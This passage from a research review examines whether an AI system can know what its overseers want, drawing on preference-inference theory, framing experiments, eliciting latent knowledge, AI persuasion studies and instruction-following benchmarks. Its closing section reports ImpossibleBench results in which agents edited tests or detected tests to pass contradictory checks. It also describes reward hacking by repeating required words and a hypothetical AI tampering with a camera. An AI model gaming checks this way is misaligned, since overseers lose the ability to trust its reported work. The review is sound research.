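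He also doubts that people would recognise their fully informed selves. He imagines one with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can explain the appeal only by saying that it's "kind of like happiness".

A reductionist can concede most of this and still defend the account for ordinary requests. We don't have to imagine a galaxy-sized brain to know what the director would do about the methods section. She would probably keep it whether she heard about the board members from an email or a colleague, before or after reading the report. Carlsmith himself accepts that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and he notes that a concept with vague boundaries can still be useful.

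Experimenters could turn this reply into a practical test by presenting the same information in several ways and orders to the director, or to people in a similar position, and including an answer in the key only if the responses agree. But this would exclude many of the hardest questions, such as which of two offices to close, where the order of the arguments might well change the director's mind.

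### The same behaviour with opposite wants

Even if what a person wants is a fact about them, an observer can't discover it from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

They describe a person using two parts. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. A planner p takes a reward function and produces a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to find a planner and a reward for which

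p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. The director's behavior therefore can't rule out any reward.

The most troubling case is a reversed planner with a reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). If the reward is reversed as well, the two reversals cancel:

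−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

For example, suppose the director keeps the cost table. One explanation is that she values keeping it at +1 and cutting it at −1, and picks the option she values more. Another is that she values keeping it at −1 and cutting it at +1, and always picks the option she values less. Both explanations predict that she keeps the table, but an assistant that accepted the second and tried to give her what she wanted would cut it.

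Now suppose she edits a report by keeping the cost table, cutting the background and overlooking a duplicated paragraph. At least four explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| A short, clear report with the costs | Sensibly, but she misses repetition | Keep the table and remove the duplicate |
| The opposite: a long, unclear report without the costs | By doing what a sensible but careless editor with the opposite aims would do | Cut the table and keep the duplicate |
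| Nothing in particular | By following a fixed routine | Anything |
| To make exactly the edits she makes | By always taking the most rewarding next step | Keep the table and the duplicate |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation, though it seems obviously right, is not the simplest. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program. The last two explanations are also very short, because a program can build them directly from the policy. The first has to describe exactly how careless she is and when, which takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as an informal conjecture, supported partly by how hard it is to specify real biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected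 what they would pay for goods. A full account of one person would have to specify why this bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Asking the director what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. The reversed director always says the opposite of what would help her, so she says that she wants the table.

The reductionist replies that a fact can exist even if behaviour alone can't prove it. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, such as that other people are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them plus enough data will be enough to infer what someone wants. An experimenter who assumes that the director usually says what she means can rule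 out the reversed explanation at once.

The assumptions then become part of the answer key. Some are safe, such as the assumption that the director doesn't want the opposite of everything she asks for, but people can reasonably disagree about others. If she has kept the background section in her last six reports, she may like it, or she may have copied an old template without thinking. Two experimenters could therefore watch her do the same thing and record different wants.

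The reply also assumes there is a correct way to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. Irving and Askell cite the economist Robert Sugden's warning against thinking of a human as a rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. Carlsmith similarly doubts that people have anything like a slot where their values are written. If these views are right, there may sometimes be no fact about whether a habit is a preference or a mistake.

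Some wants may never show up in behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that human values have a structure that can help with this. But researchers would still need something to check even a good prediction against.

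### When two ways of asking give opposite answers

A question about a theft should have the same answer however the experimenter asks it. Preferences sometimes fail this test. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students about pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
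|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If someone's wants determine both answers, they should ask a higher price for the bet they chose.

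The students chose the safer bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Students rarely made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet. Indifference doesn't explain the result, because students reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't.

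Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people work out their answers. To set a price, people start with the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the large prize has less influence. On this account, people partly construct the preference while answering.

The effect persisted when the bets were real. Fourteen students made every choice and set every price three times, with the last answer binding, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. Eleven of them reversed at least once. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic prepared, one student chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

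In interviews afterwards, the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency and, if necessary, explained how someone could exploit it. At that student's final prices, the experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. The student would have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could start again. Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this trick. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt.

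Reversals like these would make an answer key depend on how the experimenter asked. In the first experiment, students' choices and prices agreed only about 54% of the time, so a system that predicted every choice perfectly would score about 54% against a key based on prices, barely better than a coin toss. Similarly, the director might prefer the one-page summary when she sees the two side by side, but rate the three-page one higher when she reads each alone.

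A reductionist could reply that these are two different facts. The student would choose the safer bet, and he would ask a higher price for the long shot. An experimenter can put either fact in an answer key by specifying the method used to elicit it. This is reasonable, but the key then records what someone does in a particular procedure, and the experimenter still has to explain why an assistant should care about that procedure more than the other.

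Another reply is that the students may have had a considered preference and made a mistake, since nine of the eleven changed an answer after thinking about it in the interviews. But the experimenter became increasingly directive with students who resisted, so the interviews may have produced some of the new answers, just as choosing and pricing had produced the old ones.

The reductionist can also point out that Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets closely to produce reversals. People would be much less likely to reverse if one bet were clearly better. The director will reject a summary that reports a loss as a profit, whether she compares it, rates it or prices it. Constructed preferences are a bigger problem for close choices, where there may be no settled preference to discover.

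### Wanting things that may not exist

Even a stable want may not determine what should happen in the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values concern things in their own mental picture of the world, such as trees, friends and other people's happiness, which they infer and can't observe completely. Yet they want the things themselves, not just a convincing appearance of them. Someone who wants a distant stranger to be happy doesn't get what they want merely by believing that the stranger is happy.

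Wentworth's most extreme example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. There is a fact about what this person wants, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world would satisfy that want.

A request can rest on a false assumption. Suppose the director asks for a summary of a report and says "keep only the audited figures", but the auditors haven't checked any of the figures in it. The experimenter can find out exactly what the director wants and still not know which summary is correct. The nearest match might include the figures the director's own team checked, the figures the auditors will check next month, or no figures at all.

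Wentworth explains that if an AI system uses a person's model of the world, it may share their false beliefs, but if it uses its own better model, that model may not contain the things the person cares about. He uses the term "pointers problem" for the task of finding out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the person's ideas.

He also shows why approval is a poor substitute. Suppose an AI system asks people to rank possible worlds using a few pictures of each. They rank a world lower when its pictures show mass graves, but don't notice when the pictures leave out a genocide. The system could conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead would help only if they could foresee the actions' effects.

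The reductionist can reply that most of the director's ideas do correspond to something real, such as the cost table on page 12 or the board meeting on Thursday. Wentworth agrees that at least some concepts, such as "tree", pick out real patterns that even an alien could recognise. People also often find out that something they cared about doesn't exist, and they adjust. How the director would adjust if she learned that there were no audited figures is another fact about her. This reply probably works for the report, since someone can simply tell her that the figures don't exist. For less familiar cases, it brings back the question of which way of learning and reflecting should count.

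### Settling a want by deciding

When the assistant asks the director whether she wants the methods section kept, she usually decides by thinking about the board, the length of the report and the questions she might face, rather than by examining her mind. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that this is the basis of a person's special authority over their own attitudes. The director can settle what she intends by making up her mind, while an observer has to work it out from evidence.

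The judge in a story debate can't settle who stole the letter by declaring an answer. But if the director says "keep the methods section", that is normally what she intends from then on, even if she had no view a minute earlier. An assistant that claimed she intended the opposite would need a good reason, such as a slip of the tongue.

The director's authority has limits. Moran recognises that people can be wrong about themselves, and that someone may learn from a therapist that they resent a relative. The director's authority is strongest over her intentions and weaker over her tastes. She can decide to go to Bali, but she can't decide to enjoy the heat, and she may find that she hates it. Her decision also doesn't prove that she would still make it with better information.

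A reductionist would reply that a decision is an event, so what an overseer will decide is a factual question. An experimenter can ask her, record the answer and score predictions against it. This works if the AI system's arguments don't affect what she decides. If they do, the system can get a better score by changing her mind to match its prediction. An experimenter could prevent that by recording her decision before she hears any arguments, but then she would decide without the information the arguments were supposed to provide.

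A correct prediction also doesn't give the assistant her permission to act. Even if the assistant correctly predicts that she will close the smaller office, the decision is still hers, and she would have good reason to object if it sent out the notices before she had decided.

### Where an answer key exists

The reductionist is right that many questions about what the director wants have answers that experimenters could use. How many do depends on what "want" means.

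| Sense of "what she wants" | Does an answer key exist? | Who could hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of her request | Yes, except where the words are vague | Anyone who can read the request |
| Her intention | Yes, on points she has settled; on others, only once she decides | The director, or an experimenter who invented her and chose her intention |
| Her considered preference | Only where different reasonable ways of informing her lead to the same answer | Nobody at the start; an experimenter can make a prediction and check it by informing her |

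The director is the best source on what she intended, but she may not have had an intention about every detail. When she made her request, she had decided that the cost table should stay, but she may have had no view about the footnotes. If an experimenter later asks her to choose between summaries with and without footnotes, she will pick one, and her recorded choice will look just like evidence of an intention she had all along.

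Experimenters could reduce this problem by asking her, before she sees any summaries, to list what she has already decided, and by letting her answer "I don't mind" or "I haven't decided". If she doesn't mind about the footnotes, either version should count as correct. If she hasn't decided whether to keep the methods section, and it matters to her, the assistant should get credit for asking.

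## Would truthful answers about consequences be enough?

Perhaps an AI system could truthfully tell the director what would happen under each plan and let her choose, without needing to know what she wants. Experiments on factual questions would then test the AI system's whole job, even though they leave out what overseers want.

### The proposal

Suppose the director is deciding whether to close a small branch office. Under the proposal:

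1. The system lists the plans open to her.
2. It predicts truthfully what each plan would bring about, such as how much rent the company would save.
3. She compares the predictions and chooses.
4. The system carries out the plan she chose.

The system supplies the facts s and the director supplies her own intention θ, so the system never has to model θ. This is enough if she can choose well between accurately described outcomes and the system can describe those outcomes without knowing what she cares about.

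In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) proposed a similar division of labour for governments, which he calls futarchy. Voters would say what they want, elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines information badly, so he would replace that part of it and keep the way people judge values.

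Futarchy needs an official measure of welfare before anyone can bet, so somebody has to decide in advance how much a hospital counts relative to a road. The director's system would give her a list of effects to weigh herself, with no official measure.

Several researchers have proposed AI systems that could do the predicting, though none of them claims that true statements alone would be enough. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) suggest that a truthful system might help people discover which actions serve their goals. They call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true. The director needs a truthful system, because an honest but mistaken forecast could still lead her to close an office she should have kept. No system can always be right, so Evans and colleagues would require it to avoid negligent falsehoods, which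 are statements that a current AI system should have recognised as too likely to be false.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would help people with research without acting as an agent in the world. To keep it from becoming an agent, they suggest training it on an objective that doesn't depend on real-world interactions, or asking it only about hypothetical situations.

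### Getting a truthful answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the most detailed work on getting true answers from a system that has information its overseers lack. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it picks a sequence whose footage people would approve. Swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera could produce equally good footage. The system must account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, so in some sense it has the information people need. The difficulty is training it to report that information when someone asks.

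An obvious method is to train the system on questions whose answers people already know, and hope that it will also answer harder ones truthfully. Christiano and colleagues point out that a system that reports what happened would do no better in this training than one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two systems' answers differ only when the tampering is too good for people to notice. So a perfect score on questions with known answers doesn't guarantee a truthful answer to a question the director can't check.

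A solution to this problem would still cover only what Christiano and colleagues call narrow questions, which already make sense to the person asking and would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was happening. One example is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They don't count "How good are the consequences of action A?" as narrow, and they put it far outside the scope of their work. The director could find out how many people would resign if she closed the branch, but she would have to decide for herself whether that made it a bad plan.

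### Choosing which consequences to report

In an invented example, closing the branch has five effects. The numbers measure how much each effect matters to the director, with leaving the branch open set at zero.

| Effect of closing the branch | Worth to the director |
|---|---|
| Lower rent | +5 |
| One computer system instead of two | +3 |
| Less travel between offices | +2 |
| Slower service for local customers | −4 |
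| Experienced staff resign | −7 |
| Total | −1 |

If she knew about all five effects, she would keep the branch open. If the system reports only the first three, everything it tells her is true, but the plan looks worth +10. It could also make the plan look worth −11 by reporting only the last two.

This can happen without any attempt to mislead her. A system that reports whatever is easiest to quantify might include the rent and leave out the experience the company would lose. Bengio and colleagues' design might remove a system's reasons for slanting its answers, but even a system with no goals would have to leave out most consequences. Closing a branch also changes which roads people drive on and how many sandwiches a nearby café sells, and nobody could read a complete list of such effects.

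A sensible report would include the effects that matter most, but the numbers in the table show only how much this director values each effect. Another director, who could easily hire replacements, might count the resignations as −2, which would make the plan worth +4 to her. So in step 2, before either director has chosen anything, the system already needs a model of what she wants in order to pick the effects most important to her.

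Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they leave this out of their main standard because they think it is too vague to apply fairly. Their standard covers only falsehoods and almost always permits silence. A system that stated nothing would meet it perfectly, so they add that developers should also make systems more likely to state what is true when asked.

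Asking is also how they would deal with misleading answers. In what they call truthfulness amplification, the user follows up a statement with further questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge it to be misleading. The director could do this in several ways, and they differ in how much the system has to know about her:

- "How many people would resign?" requires no model of her wants, because she has supplied the topic herself. But she has to think of it, like the judge of a consultancy who has to think of asking what was under the cook's apron.
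- "Have you left anything out?" requires no model either, but the true answer is always yes.
- "Would a trusted third party call this report misleading?" requires a model of what people in general care about. It would probably bring up the resignations, but not an effect that matters only to her.
- "Have you left out anything I would care about?" is the question she needs answered, and the system can answer it only by predicting what she cares about.

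A second AI system arguing against the closure would have a reason to mention the resignations without being asked, but it would still have to guess which of the many omitted effects would matter to her.

Experimenters could measure how much the selection matters by letting people choose based on a system's short report, then showing them a much longer list of effects and counting how many people change their minds. A low count would be weaker evidence than a high one, because whoever writes the longer list also has to select what to include, and people might overlook things in it.

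### The same facts in different words

Even if the director had a complete list, its wording could affect her choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. The students chose between two programmes and were told to treat the estimates of their outcomes as exact. One group read how many people would be saved, and the other read how many would die.

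| Version | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance of saving 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die: 78% |

The two versions describe the same programmes. Unlike the director in the branch example, the students weren't missing any information, because they could subtract 200 from 600 themselves. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. The disease was imaginary, and students answering a short questionnaire may not think as hard as someone deciding about real lives. But Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

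A truthful system still has to choose how to word its answer. It could tell the director that 35 of the company's 120 staff would lose their jobs or that 85 would keep them, and her decision on the closure might depend on which it chose.

She could guard against this by asking for both descriptions and checking whether she makes the same choice each time. The system could help without a model of her wants, since it only has to restate the same facts. Experimenters wouldn't need an answer key either, because they could count how many people changed their choice.

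If the director approves the closure under one description and rejects it under the other, the check has shown that the wording influences her, but not which choice to trust. Tversky and Kahneman compare such reversals to two mountains that seem to change in relative height when the viewer moves. A surveyor can measure the mountains to settle which is taller, but there is no equivalent measurement for the students' choices, so a system that picked the "right" description for each person would have to rely on its own view of what that person really wanted.

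### True statements that change what people want

Learning a fact often changes a person's choice without changing their aims. If the director rejects the closure after hearing about the resignations, she may have wanted to keep experienced staff all along. The proposal depends on this kind of change. It works less well if the information changes her aims, because her choice then depends partly on which information the system selected.

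The best recent evidence on how information from AI systems changes minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI systems and people argue for British policies in text conversations with members of the public. The AI systems moved participants' agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. They also made far more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, the AI systems made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

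Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the claims were accurate. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the conversations were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also bad at telling when a partner's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that the partner had lied or made things up.

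These results are correlations, and none of the experiments restricted an AI system to true claims, so they don't show how persuasive a strictly truthful system would be. But they give little reason to think that removing the false claims would make a system unpersuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI systems also persuaded people largely through facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems in their study to persuade, whereas a system describing the effects of a closure would have no such instruction. But it would also give the director a lot of information quickly, and she might be no better at judging it than the people in the study.

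These experiments also make it hard to tell whether people's aims changed. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 encouraged people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children by giving them concrete facts about what donations achieve. It raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Some donors may have already cared about children's welfare and learned how to help, while others may have come to care more, but the donation looks the same in both cases.

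Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. If the director approves a closure on the day she reads the system's report but would have rejected it by the following spring, it isn't obvious which choice the system should act on.

Sometimes the plan would change the director herself. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child. People can't fully know what this will be like until they do it, and doing it may change what they care about. Suppose the director is thinking of moving abroad to run another office. A truthful system might predict that she will be glad of her choice whether she goes or stays. That prediction could be correct without helping her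 decide.

Christiano and colleagues discuss influences that change someone's values without her noticing. In their example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advert so well that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote her time to making paperclips. She could look back over those years and see nothing wrong, and narrow questions wouldn't expose the advert either. They tentatively suggest considering all the other adverts she might have seen, given that she had no strong preference between them. In nearly all of those futures she thinks making paperclips like this is a bad idea, so the system should give little weight to the one future in which she doesn't.

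This wouldn't require anyone to recognise manipulation, but the system would need an extensive model of what the director wants to predict what she would come to value in each of those futures. The majority could also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, so the ordinary atmosphere would look like the exception. The method might also discount a good argument that the director would come across in only one future out of a hundred.

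### Decisions nobody has time to make

The proposal also assumes that the director has time to choose. If an AI system running a project for her made 2,000 choices a day, spending a minute on each would take her more than 33 hours. *ARC's first technical report*, an online discussion of the diamond problem, raises a related worry that the world may become strange much faster than people can understand it.

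More time wouldn't fully solve this, because people who judge decisions one at a time can end up with a combination they would reject. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The table shows the most and least popular combinations.

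| Choices | Combined result | Chosen as two decisions | Chosen as one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | 25% chance to win $240, 75% chance to lose $760 | 73% | 0% |
| Risky gain, sure loss | 25% chance to win $250, 75% chance to lose $750 | 3% | 100% |

The second combination is $10 better whatever happens. Everyone had accurate information about each option, yet hardly anyone ended up with that combination when making the choices separately. All 86 people in another group chose it when they saw the combined results.

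A system could avoid this by describing whole combinations of decisions. But twenty decisions with two options each can be combined in more than a million ways, so the system would have to choose a few to show the director. It would also have to choose which of its 2,000 daily decisions were worth her attention. To choose well in both cases, it would need some idea of what she would care about.

Futarchy avoids much of this difficulty because speculators can apply the same measure of welfare to every policy. The director could similarly give the system a standing rule, such as never to approve anything that eliminates more than five jobs. Either way, someone has to write down what matters before seeing each decision, and the director's rule would be a simple model of what she wants.

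### "Would I object if I knew everything?"

The director could instead tell the system to check, before each action, whether she would object if she knew everything about it. This would cover effects she hadn't thought to ask about and decisions she had no time to make. But the system can't do this without predicting her reactions. Supposing that she knows everything also brings back the difficulties with idealised preferences, such as whether her answer would depend on the order in which she learned things. A system that could predict her objections reliably would hardly need to report consequences to her, since it could rule out the plans she would object to itself.

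A more modest question would be whether she would object if she knew about one particular effect. The system would still need a model of her wants, but she could check its predictions. If it made 2,000 choices in a day without consulting her, it could pick 20 at random, tell her about one effect of each, and compare her reactions with its predictions. No experiment on story questions could supply those reactions.

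Christiano and colleagues hope that a much simpler model would be enough. Under their proposal, the director would compare versions of herself as they might be in 24 hours, using narrow questions to find out what had happened to each. She would never have to judge a plan's long-term consequences. If one version had missed a meal and the other had eaten, she would probably prefer to leave later decisions to the one who had eaten. That version would choose another person to delegate to, usually a slightly later version of herself, and so on. The system would take whichever action it predicted the last person in this long chain would like.

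Only the director would make a choice, because everyone after her exists only in the system's predictions. Christiano and colleagues accept that the system must be capable of basic reasoning about what people want and what they would say in future. They argue that this is a modest requirement, because the system would mainly have to keep people safe, preserve their options, and wait for them to decide. It wouldn't need to work out their eventual values.

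It is reasonable to hope that truthful answers about consequences would be enough to avoid a catastrophe. Nearly everyone wants to be alive, fed and free to think things over, so the system could learn this without knowing anything particular about the director. Such answers help much less with her ordinary requests. If she asks the system to shorten a report, she will be safe and well fed whether it cuts the methods section or the background, and the report is due on Thursday, too soon to wait for her to become wiser. The system would have to ask her which section she wants to keep, or predict her answer.

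## Instruction-following tests: literal compliance and what was meant

Sometimes the finance director tells the system part of what she wants, such as a limit of 40 words, and a program can check that part. Researchers build instruction-following tests out of rules like this. The experimenter doesn't need a judge, or a list of correct answers, since many different responses can satisfy one rule. These tests are closer to everyday requests than questions about a stolen letter. But they measure literal compliance, which means satisfying the wording of a request or its check, whether or not the response does what the person meant.

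### How a program marks a response

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind. It leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what would count as following them. Its 25 kinds of rule cover keywords, length, language, capital letters, punctuation, formatting and how a response begins or ends. For example, one forbids commas and another sets the exact number of bullet points.

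Each of the 541 prompts combines a basic task with one to three randomly chosen rules. The researchers used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed, and to reword the rest, then checked every prompt by hand. Because the rules were chosen at random, nobody had a reason for wanting an essay without commas, so a response could not follow that rule but miss its purpose.

Each rule has a short program that decides whether a response follows it. For a word limit, the program only counts the words. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The response names John Gamgee, but it would also have passed with a wrong name. Another prompt asks for a funny name for a time zone and tells the model to repeat the request first. The program checks only whether the response repeats the request.

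A program can also be too literal. If a prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type prevent a match. Zhou and colleagues score every response in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks versions made with any combination of three edits: removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is") and deleting the last line. That gives eight versions, including the unedited one, and the rule counts as followed if any of them passes. Loose scoring corrects some unfair failures but can also pass a response that broke the rule, such as one that is under the word limit only after the program deletes its first line.

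"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" reports accuracy at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all rules that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it followed every rule. In 2023, under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the rules but followed every rule in only 76.9% of the prompts.

### A response that passes and fails

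In an invented example, the director needs an entry for the board's agenda, so that members know before Thursday what they have to decide. She asks the system to summarise her report in at most 40 words, use the word "cost" at least twice and end with the exact phrase "Full report on request." It produces this:

> The report discusses cost at length. It considers cost in several ways and reaches a number of conclusions about cost. The board will find it useful. **Full report on request.**

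| Rule | What the response does | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | Uses 30 | Pass | Pass |
| "Cost" at least twice | Uses it three times | Pass | Pass |
| Ends with the exact phrase | Puts the phrase in bold | Fail | Pass |
| **Instruction-level accuracy** | | 67% | 100% |
| **Prompt-level accuracy** | | 0% | 100% |

The response is perfect under loose scoring, and its only fault under strict scoring is the bold type. But it is useless to the director, because a board member would learn nothing about the report from it.

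A 43-word entry that gave the year's loss, the cost of a new warehouse and the decision facing the board would fail the strict length check. She would probably still prefer it unless the agenda has room for only 40 words, but the program can't distinguish a firm limit from a rough one.

IFEval is still a reasonable test of a narrow skill. Some limits are firm, such as the length of a field on a form, and a system that can't keep to them will fail its users however well it understands what they want.

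### Training on the checks

IFEval soon became too easy. By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored over 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued that most models had learned IFEval's 25 kinds of rule without becoming much better at following rules in general. They tested this with IFBench, which combines 58 new kinds of rule with requests from real chatbot users. One rule requires a response to have two statements for every question, and another requires, for example, every third word to be in French. Leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Scores have probably risen since then, as they did on IFEval.

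Because a program can instantly check whether a response follows these rules, developers can also use the result as a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, using rules that don't appear in IFBench. They also measured the general quality of its responses with AlpacaEval 2, which uses another language model as the judge.

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
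|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for following rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for following rules and for general quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The model became much better at following rules, including unfamiliar ones, but its responses got worse. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 was given each prompt without the rules and rated how well the responses answered it. It rated the model's responses from before the training higher.

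In an extreme case of literal compliance from the paper, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also set a minimum length and required certain words and some highlighted text. The model wrote the required words in bold over and over.

As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. If V is the reward from the rule checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

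- V + 1 if V is above zero and S is above 7;
- V − 0.5 if V is above zero and S is 7 or lower;
- V if V is zero or lower.

Suppose a prompt has one rule, worth one point. A good response that follows the rule earns 2, a useless response that follows it earns 0.5, and an excellent response that breaks it earns 0. Training would therefore still favour the director's empty 30-word summary over the informative 43-word one. The remedy restored most of the lost quality but lost most of the improvement on IFBench. The reward model had learned from general preference data, so its scores were not specific to any one user.

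Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rules people set in practice are hard to check with a program, and that some of their own may seem contrived. They checked their prompts by hand and cut any where a model could follow the rule only by failing the task. This made the scores easier to interpret, but it removed the cases where the wording of a request conflicts most sharply with its purpose.

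### Adding a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a language model uses to mark a response. It can cover things a word counter can't, such as tone or whether a summary includes the main finding. InFoBench, one of the benchmarks Pyatkin and colleagues describe, splits an instruction into separate requirements and has a language model mark each one. The benchmark in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) combines the two methods. Each instruction includes at least one rule about something like word count and at least one about meaning.

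*VerIF* (2025) used both code and a model judge to provide training rewards. The trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72.0% on CFBench. Without the model judge, the scores fell to 74.7% and 59.0%. In two versions of the training without code checks, the IFEval score fell to 81.7% and 76.2%, while the CFBench score hardly changed. The model judge therefore led to improvements that the code checks could not, at least as measured by CFBench. But according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), CFBench itself relies mainly on a language model with a checklist. If that model and the training judge tend to overlook the same faults, the training could reinforce those faults without lowering the CFBench score.

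A rubric for the director's agenda entry might have three items:

- It says that the company made a loss.
- It gives the cost of the warehouse.
- It says what the board has to decide.

The 30-word response meets none of them, so the rubric catches the failure that the program missed.

Whoever writes the rubric has to know what belongs in it. A language model that writes one from the request alone has no more information about the director than the model being tested. It may guess that she wants the warehouse cost because most directors would. In that case, a high score shows only that both models made the same guess.

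If the director writes the rubric herself, it includes only what she thought to list. Suppose the report also covers a planned branch closure, and staff can read the agenda. She doesn't want them to learn about the closure that way, but she thinks this is too obvious to write down. A summary that announces the closure could still get full marks on all three items. Counting the items would also give the warehouse cost the same weight as the decision, although an agenda entry without the decision would be nearly worthless to her.

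### Tests that contradict the instructions

In the agenda example, the rules conflicted with their purpose by accident. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such conflicts deliberately in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs to fix in real software projects. Each task comes with a written specification and tests for the finished code, and they changed the tests to contradict the specification.

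In one version, the researchers changed a single expected result, so a test might require 5 from a function that should return 4. In the other, they kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it, so an ordinary program could never pass both. They told the AI agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had broken its instructions, so the ideal score was zero.

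GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the result it required, or that counted the test's calls and changed its output accordingly.

The 54% figure is better evidence of deliberate cheating than the 76%. In a large software project, an agent might mistake one odd expected result for a real requirement missing from the specification. Two tests that require different results from the same code are much harder to misread this way.

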